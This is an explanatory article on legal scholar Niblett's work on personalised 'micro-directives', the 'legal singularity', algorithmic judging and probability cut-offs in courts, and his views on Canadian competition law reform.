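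The objection about private agency seems weaker in the traffic example, because a driver who obeys an ordinary speed limit isn't exercising much judgement either. The objection is stronger when the commands spread to choices that the law now leaves partly to the individual, such as how to care for a child or run a small business. Someone who received an instruction for each of these choices might always comply with the law and seldom have to think about what was reasonable.

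A person can still disobey an instruction, but some technology removes that option. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (2025) is about measures that make a violation impossible or unfeasibly difficult, such as a car that will not exceed the speed limit. Both that article and Endicott and Yeung use the phrase "technological management", but a driver has more freedom in a car that only displays a limit of 80 than in one that cannot exceed it. Casey and Niblett's proposal, as they describe it, needs only the display. A government with the data to send that limit to the car would be well placed to make the car enforce it.

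Casey and Niblett do not appear to have published a direct reply to Endicott and Yeung.

### The legal singularity

In 2016 Niblett published "Law in the Future", a short article with Benjamin Alarie and Yoon. It offers what they call a positive preview of the future, in which law is self-driving and more democratic and reaches a "legal singularity". The legal singularity is a future in which technology has removed practically all uncertainty about what the law requires. The idea is chiefly Alarie's, and he set it out in a separate article that year.

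Micro-directives and better prediction could each happen without the other. A city could use micro-directives for traffic while the rest of its law stayed just as uncertain. Legislatures could also keep passing ordinary rules and standards even if prediction became almost perfect.

Alarie argues that the world will produce more data and that machines will get better at finding patterns in it. Alarie says sceptics will be right until events "inevitably" prove them wrong. The prediction is for some time this century, so no near-term failure could count against it.

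Deakin and Markou (2020), in *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*, object that it treats legal judgments as the results of a calculation made without any social context. They see law as a social institution in which people argue about meaning and courts' power is legitimate only if courts follow procedures people accept. Alarie expects that no one person will be able to fully understand the eventual system, and Deakin and Markou fear that nobody could then scrutinize its decisions morally.

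The complaint about a vacuum is partly unfair, since a model trained on real rulings will pick up social and political influences on judges. But this only helps it predict rulings. If courts have treated one group of workers badly for thirty years, an accurate model will predict that they'll continue, and someone still has to be able to say that they should stop.

In *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?* (2020), Robert Weber assumes for the sake of argument that software can determine how the law applies to anyone in any circumstances, and asks what would be missing. He distinguishes two reasons for wanting predictable law. One, which he traces to Hobbes, is that people need notice of the law so that they can plan. The other, from Locke, is that predictability restrains arbitrary power, because a government that has to act through intelligible laws must give reasons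 that citizens can contest. Perfect prediction would provide notice but not necessarily restraint, since a dictator's decrees could also be perfectly predictable.

Weber also worries about universality. Law is supposed to apply to everyone as members of one community, and software that treats each person as a unique set of data points may leave little room for the idea of rights that all people share. This seems to be a stronger objection to personalised commands than to prediction itself, since a very predictable legal system could still have the same rules for everyone.

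Casey and Niblett had already addressed arbitrary power in 2019, arguing that a government that fixes a law's goal and algorithm in advance cannot change the law afterwards to punish people it dislikes, as it can with a vague standard. This argument meets part of Weber's concern, and critics of micro-directives tend to give it too little credit. But it does not help if the goal was bad from the start, or if citizens cannot tell from their own instructions what the goal was. Casey and Niblett seem not to have published a reply to Weber's article or to Deakin and Markou's.

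## Views on machine judging, innovation and competition, 2018 to 2026

Micro-directives would replace the law that judges apply. A smaller step would be to keep the existing law and let a machine decide disputes by predicting how a court would rule and treating that prediction as the ruling. Niblett has discussed this possibility several times since 2019 and has become more careful about it.

In March 2019, Niblett gave a talk titled "Why We Should Not Fear 'Machines' in the Legal System" at TEDxUofT, an event at the University of Toronto, according to his CV. The event's theme was the grey areas between extremes, according to TED's event page.

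In an undated notice for one of Niblett's workshops, the University of Toronto said that "prediction machines" might help people know their rights and get access to justice, but asked what happens if courts use them instead of judges. Niblett had already made the first point in support of prediction software. His papers from 2020 onwards address the question about judges, and they are less reassuring than the title of his talk.

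### Dismissed workers and the gender gap

A model trained on past rulings will repeat any bias in them. In *Algorithms as Legal Decisions* (2020), Niblett looked for one such bias in the notice periods that Canadian courts award to dismissed workers. In the leading case, from 1960, the court told judges to consider the type of job, the worker's age and length of service, and the chance of finding similar work. The court also said there could be no catalogue of reasonable periods, and thousands of disputes followed.

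Kenneth Thornicroft, another Canadian scholar, had studied 132 appeal decisions from 2000 to 2011 and found that women received about a month and a half less notice than comparable men. Niblett analyzed 1,728 decisions by judges and arbitrators from 1997 to 2019, including 562 with female plaintiffs. He discloses that researchers at Blue J helped create the data. The average award was 10.15 months, and women again received about a month and a half less than men.

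But the women in these cases were younger, had worked for their employers for less time and earned less. Once Niblett held these and other relevant factors constant, the difference was 0.165 months in women's favour, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The small margin of error makes a direct penalty for women of much more than a week unlikely in this model.

Niblett largely reproduced Thornicroft's result when he applied the same method to only the appeals from the same years. The gap disappeared when he applied that method to all 871 decisions from those years, including trials and tribunals. He also suggests that the bias has faded since 2011, but the evidence for this is thinner because he had only 78 later appeals, and a sample that small could easily miss a real gap.

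Holding job and salary constant is a sensible way to test whether judges treat a woman differently from a man in the same position, but it hides any bias that works through jobs and salaries. Of the 127 clerical workers in the data, 110 were women, and clerical workers received significantly shorter notice in two of his four full models. Upper managers, who were disproportionately men, received longer notice.

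Employees with higher pay also received longer notice. The men earned $102,292 a year on average and the women $62,521. Based on the figures in Niblett's first full model, that difference alone would change the notice period by roughly two-thirds of a month. Since the final payment is the notice period multiplied by salary, lower pay reduces it both directly and through shorter notice. Niblett therefore says his findings do not show that the law is free of gender bias.

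Removing gender from a prediction model would not solve this, because the model would still predict smaller awards for clerks than for managers. More flexible machine learning predicts awards better than his simple models do, but it may find more patterns related to gender.

### Letting the algorithm set the award

Niblett illustrates how a court might use such a model with the example of Sam, a 49-year-old middle manager in Ontario who has lost a $100,000 job after 12 years. The employer offers 4 months, Sam wants 18, and a model trained on every earlier decision predicts 12 months. Niblett compares this to surveying all the judges who have ever decided such a case. If the court simply adopted the prediction, Sam's award would no longer depend on which judge heard the claim. Niblett writes that if both sides knew the algorithm in advance, they would have nothing of substance to argue about.

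But the law would stop evolving. Although an algorithm can average out the quirks of individual judges, it would make permanent any prejudice that runs through all the cases. Niblett concludes that a society should base rulings on past decisions only if it is "overwhelmingly satisfied with the content of the existing case law". Few areas of law would pass that test, and his own evidence on clerks and managers suggests that the law on notice periods might not.

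He also considers an algorithm that predicts how long someone like Sam takes to find a similar job, without using judges' decisions. It could draw on data from millions of dismissed workers. But people with long notice periods can afford to search for longer, so the data would partly reflect the current law. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a similar job and whether notice is meant to cover the search. Casey and Niblett had raised this problem of agreeing on a goal when discussing personalised law.

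### What to do with an 80 per cent chance

A notice period is a number of months, so a court can award the same figure that a model predicts, such as 12 months. Many other legal questions have only two possible answers, and a prediction of 80 per cent is a probability rather than one of those answers.

In *Will Robot Judges Change Litigation and Settlement Outcomes*, Casey and Niblett (2020) examined how several ways of using algorithms in court would affect trials and settlements. In *Problems with Probability*, Casey and Niblett (2023) focused on the most obvious one, finding the defendant liable whenever the predicted chance of liability is above 50 per cent. Its appeal is that it could resolve cases faster. Nearly 15 per cent of the civil cases that Ontario courts resolved in 2019–20 had taken more than two years, and the average civil dispute in France and Italy took almost two years.

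In their example, a cyclist named Pattie is hurt when she swerves to avoid a car going the wrong way, and she sues a delivery company for $1 million. Software analyses a blurry image of the licence plate and estimates an 80 per cent chance that the car belonged to Xavier, one of the company's drivers. Casey and Niblett see no new difficulty here, because either Xavier was driving or he wasn't, and treating 80 per cent as a yes minimizes mistakes.

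They illustrate this with an urn of 80 black balls and 20 white ones. Someone who always guesses black will be wrong 20 times in 100, while someone who guesses black 80 times and white 20 times will be wrong about 32 times. (The article says 28, an arithmetic slip that understates its own point.)

Now suppose that everyone agrees Xavier was driving, and the dispute is over whether he was the company's employee, which would make the company liable. A model predicts an 80 per cent chance that a court would find that he was. This time there is no hidden fact to discover. Judges would find that the driver was an employee in 80 of every 100 such cases, while a court that used the cut-off would do so in all 100.

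The larger effect is on the many cases that settle. If both sides know the odds, they will settle for roughly the plaintiff's chance of winning multiplied by the amount at stake. The table applies this reasoning to a $1 million claim, ignoring legal costs. In the last column, the machine decides only cases where the plaintiff's chance of winning is below 5 or above 95 per cent.

| Chance of winning | Settlement now | With a 50 per cent cut-off | Machine decides easy cases only |
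|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 49% | $490,000 | $0 | $490,000 |
| 51% | $510,000 | $1,000,000 | $510,000 |
| 80% | $800,000 | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| 97% | $970,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two plaintiffs with almost identical claims, one with a 49 per cent chance of winning and the other with 51 per cent, would receive amounts $1 million apart instead of similar settlements. Companies would take more or less care depending on which side of the 50 per cent line they expected to fall. Lawyers would also argue over the software, since two reasonable models can give 49 and 51 per cent on the same facts.

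How bad this is depends on where the other 20 per cent comes from. Casey and Niblett mention two possible sources, facts the model does not record and differences between judges, but do not pursue the distinction. If the model is missing relevant facts, the cut-off gives the wrong answer to people whose cases were different. But if the result depends on which judge hears the case, the cut-off removes an element of luck, and Niblett had counted that as a benefit in Sam's case.

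Casey and Niblett consider three alternatives:

- The court could award 80 per cent of the damages. Settlements would barely change, but a defendant with a 2 per cent chance of losing would always have to pay something.
- The court could find 80 out of 100 such defendants liable at random. This also preserves settlements, at the price of openly arbitrary justice.
- The machine could decide only the easy cases, as in the last column of the table. This does the least damage, but a court that wants to clear its backlog will be tempted to keep widening the definition of "easy".

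A judge could also treat the prediction as one piece of information among many. Casey and Niblett doubt that this would save much time, and they cite research in which letting judges choose whether to follow a risk score made their biases worse.

The software is also most reliable in easy cases. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a model on fifteen years of US Supreme Court material, and it predicted the result in 82 per cent of cases in the 2024 term, beating existing benchmarks. But if the Court had adopted the predictions as its rulings, nearly one case in five would have come out differently.

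### Instant advice and instant rulings

Niblett's 2024 article with Yoon on the sources of disagreement in lawsuits further narrows the case for prediction. Vivo, Katz and Ruhl (2024), in *A complexity science approach to law and governance*, summarise it as a challenge to the optimistic view that AI can significantly improve litigation. For example, Sam and the employer might disagree about whether Sam was any good at the job, and a prediction of 12 months would not settle that.

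These papers qualify Niblett's earlier optimism. In 2018 he, Alarie and Yoon expected AI to help resolve disputes more efficiently. By 2024 he and Yoon were warning that it often would not, and he and Casey had shown that even a perfectly accurate prediction could distort the law if a court adopted it in the wrong way. Niblett and Casey set aside bias and secrecy, so their point would hold even if engineers solved both problems.

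Niblett still favors faster justice, however. In August 2025 he told Haikara (2025), in *Donald Harrison Chair in AI and Technology*, that it was not clear to him why courts should need years to decide cases. He recalled predicting that people would learn instantly whether their conduct was lawful, and said that large language models could now answer very detailed questions without the structured data that Blue J once had to create. He then asked where to draw the line between instant legal advice from a machine and an instant ruling.

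He left the question open, but *Problems with Probability* partly answers it. If a machine advises Pattie that she has an 80 per cent chance of winning, she will probably settle for about $800,000. If the same prediction decides the case under a 50 per cent cut-off, she gets $1 million. Pattie can also ignore advice and ask a judge to disagree with it, whereas a ruling binds her.

In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Automated decision-making in courts of law*, Nathalie Smuha distinguishes more firmly between systems that support judges and systems that decide. She argues that the rule of law includes rights, such as those to equality and a remedy, as well as correct procedure. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, expect AI judging to change what people want from courts. Because machines are efficient and at least appear impartial, the public may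 come to value standardised decisions over a judge's moral discretion.

In *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) asks whether a machine's output should count as law even if it reproduces human legal reasoning perfectly. Replying to a similar worry in 2020, Niblett argued that it has less force when algorithms are built on the decisions of human judges. His reply explains where the content of a ruling comes from, but not why a losing party should accept a ruling that no judge made.

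Niblett seems to share some of this concern. He told Haikara that law students need to understand legal argument and how the law helps society, or law will become "a button-pushing exercise". He still expects legal services to change enormously within ten years.

### Regulation and competition policy

Niblett's views on economic policy are based on his belief that innovation makes life better. He told Haikara that his great regret was not living 100 or 200 years from now. He thinks the law should encourage new technology as well as control it, and that Canada should use policy to attract more investment in its young AI companies.

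In 2018 he wrote a commentary on machine learning and regulatory reform in Ontario for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Toronto think tank. He was applying to provincial policy a subject that he, Alarie and Yoon had presented to computer scientists two years earlier. The distinction he drew in 2020 between copying decisions and pursuing a goal also applies to regulators. A model trained on a regulator's past decisions will reproduce the habits behind them. To find out which decisions worked, the regulator can train the model on results, such as workplace injuries.

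His position on competition law is more conservative. By 2021, pressure was growing to rewrite the Competition Act, Canada's main law on mergers, cartels and dominant firms, because of companies such as Google and Amazon. In "Up to the Task", published that November by the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, an Ottawa think tank, Niblett and the American antitrust scholar Daniel Sokol argued that Canada did not need sweeping changes to deal with such companies.

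In February 2023 Niblett argued in a second commentary for the institute that stronger enforcement of the existing act would be better than a dramatic overhaul. An article from the same year, "The Competition Act, Not the Competitors Act", echoes the old antitrust principle that the law should protect competition for the sake of customers, not protect firms from rivals that serve customers better. Another argument for caution is practical, since courts have already interpreted the old wording and a new law can bring years of uncertainty.

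The Competition Bureau, which enforces the act, thought the act itself was the problem. It objected most to the "efficiencies defence", which allowed a merger that harmed competition if the cost savings were large enough. In the early 2000s this defence let Canada's two largest propane distributors merge, although together they had about 70 per cent of the market. Stronger enforcement would not have prevented that, because the bureau had already challenged the merger and lost. The act's penalties were also weak. Until 2022 the maximum for a first abuse of a dominant position was C$10 million, which is trivial for a company the size of Google.

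Parliament mostly sided with the critics and amended the act three times:

- In June 2022 it raised the maximum penalty for abuse of dominance to three times the benefit gained, or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue if nobody can reasonably calculate the benefit. It also made it a crime for employers to agree to fix wages.
- In December 2023 it abolished the efficiencies defence and gave the bureau stronger powers to study whole markets.
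- In June 2024 it required companies to justify mergers that significantly increase concentration, generally including those that give the merged firm more than 30 per cent of a market.

The 2024 change moved merger law from a standard towards a rule. In a 2021 article on micro-directives and merger review, Casey and Niblett had explored a different way to make the law more specific.

In November 2024 the bureau sued Google over its online advertising business. The case gives some support to both sides of the debate, because the bureau was enforcing a decades-old prohibition, as Niblett would have wanted, but asked for a penalty that the law had not allowed before 2022.

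### The Donald Harrison Chair

Niblett became the first holder of the Donald Harrison Chair in AI and Technology on 1 January 2026, as Law Times' *Google partnerships head creates AI and technology chair at U of T* reported. Harrison, a 1997 graduate of the law school and Google's president for global partnerships and corporate development, endowed the chair with a personal gift. He was involved in Google's acquisitions of YouTube, the advertising technology company DoubleClick and the AI laboratory DeepMind.

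The university announced the gift in August 2025, well over a year after Niblett's last listed paper on competition policy, so there is no reason to think it influenced his position. Readers of any later work he does on large technology companies should still know about the connection.

The University of Toronto Faculty of Law's profile of Niblett lists no publications after 2024, though such lists are often out of date. His most substantial public statements since then are those he made when the university announced the chair.
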